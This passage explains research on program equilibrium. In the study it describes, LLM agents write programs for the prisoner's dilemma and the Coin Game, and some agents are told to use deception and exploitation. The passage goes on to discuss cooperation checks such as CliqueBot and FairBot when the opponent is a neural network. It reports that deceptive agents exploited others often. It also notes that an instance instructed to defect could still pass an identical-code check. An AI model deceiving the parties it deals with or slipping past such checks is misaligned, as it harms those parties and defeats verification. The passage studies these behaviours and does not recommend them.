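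The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. In the Coin Game, a player gets 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever the opponent takes one. The researchers gave agents one of three instructions: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where it helped.

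The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but did not score much better than their opponents. Agents of all three kinds generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost a little to exploitation. One deceptive agent wrote a program for the Coin Game that tried each of its possible moves, predicted the opponent's reply, and chose the move with the best result.

The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers replaced the other two kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

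These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they seem. The programs played ten rounds, so they could punish defection by retaliating in later rounds, without reading any code. This is largely what happened in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. In both games the programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The population study also compared only three instructions, so some other program might have done better. FairBot was designed for games of a single round, so a test of that purpose would have the programs play only one.

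### When the source code is a neural network

A neural network is also a program, and its "source code" is mostly its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some methods for judging an opponent still work when the opponent is a neural network.

| Method | What happens if the opponent is a neural network |
|---|---|
| Comparing the code, like CliqueBot | Works for exact copies, but any further training changes the weights |
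| Proving what the opponent will do, like FairBot | Out of reach for large networks so far |
| Running the opponent, like εGroundedFairBot | Works for anyone with access to the network |
| Measuring similarity | Works if the players can trust the measurement |
| Reading a program that the network has written | Works if that program really determines the action |

Exact copies, which are rare in human life, are normal for AI. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances. But two instances of one model may act for different people and follow different instructions. If an agent's code includes its instructions, CliqueBot would defect against an instance with different instructions. If it doesn't, a company could instruct its copy to defect, and the copy would still pass CliqueBot's check for identical code.

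The players also need to know that the network they have examined is the one that will act. The same problem arises with Clifton's robots, and access to the weights doesn't solve it. Hammond and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that can prove which model produced an output, and others for checking a system without revealing private data. These methods would help practical cooperation between AI systems more than a shorter proof of Löb's theorem would.

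### MIRI's later direction

MIRI no longer leads this research. In 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication and parted ways with its agent foundations team. It now campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and its technical governance team studies how governments could verify and enforce one. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Such an agreement would itself require each rival to hold back only if it can check that the others are doing so.
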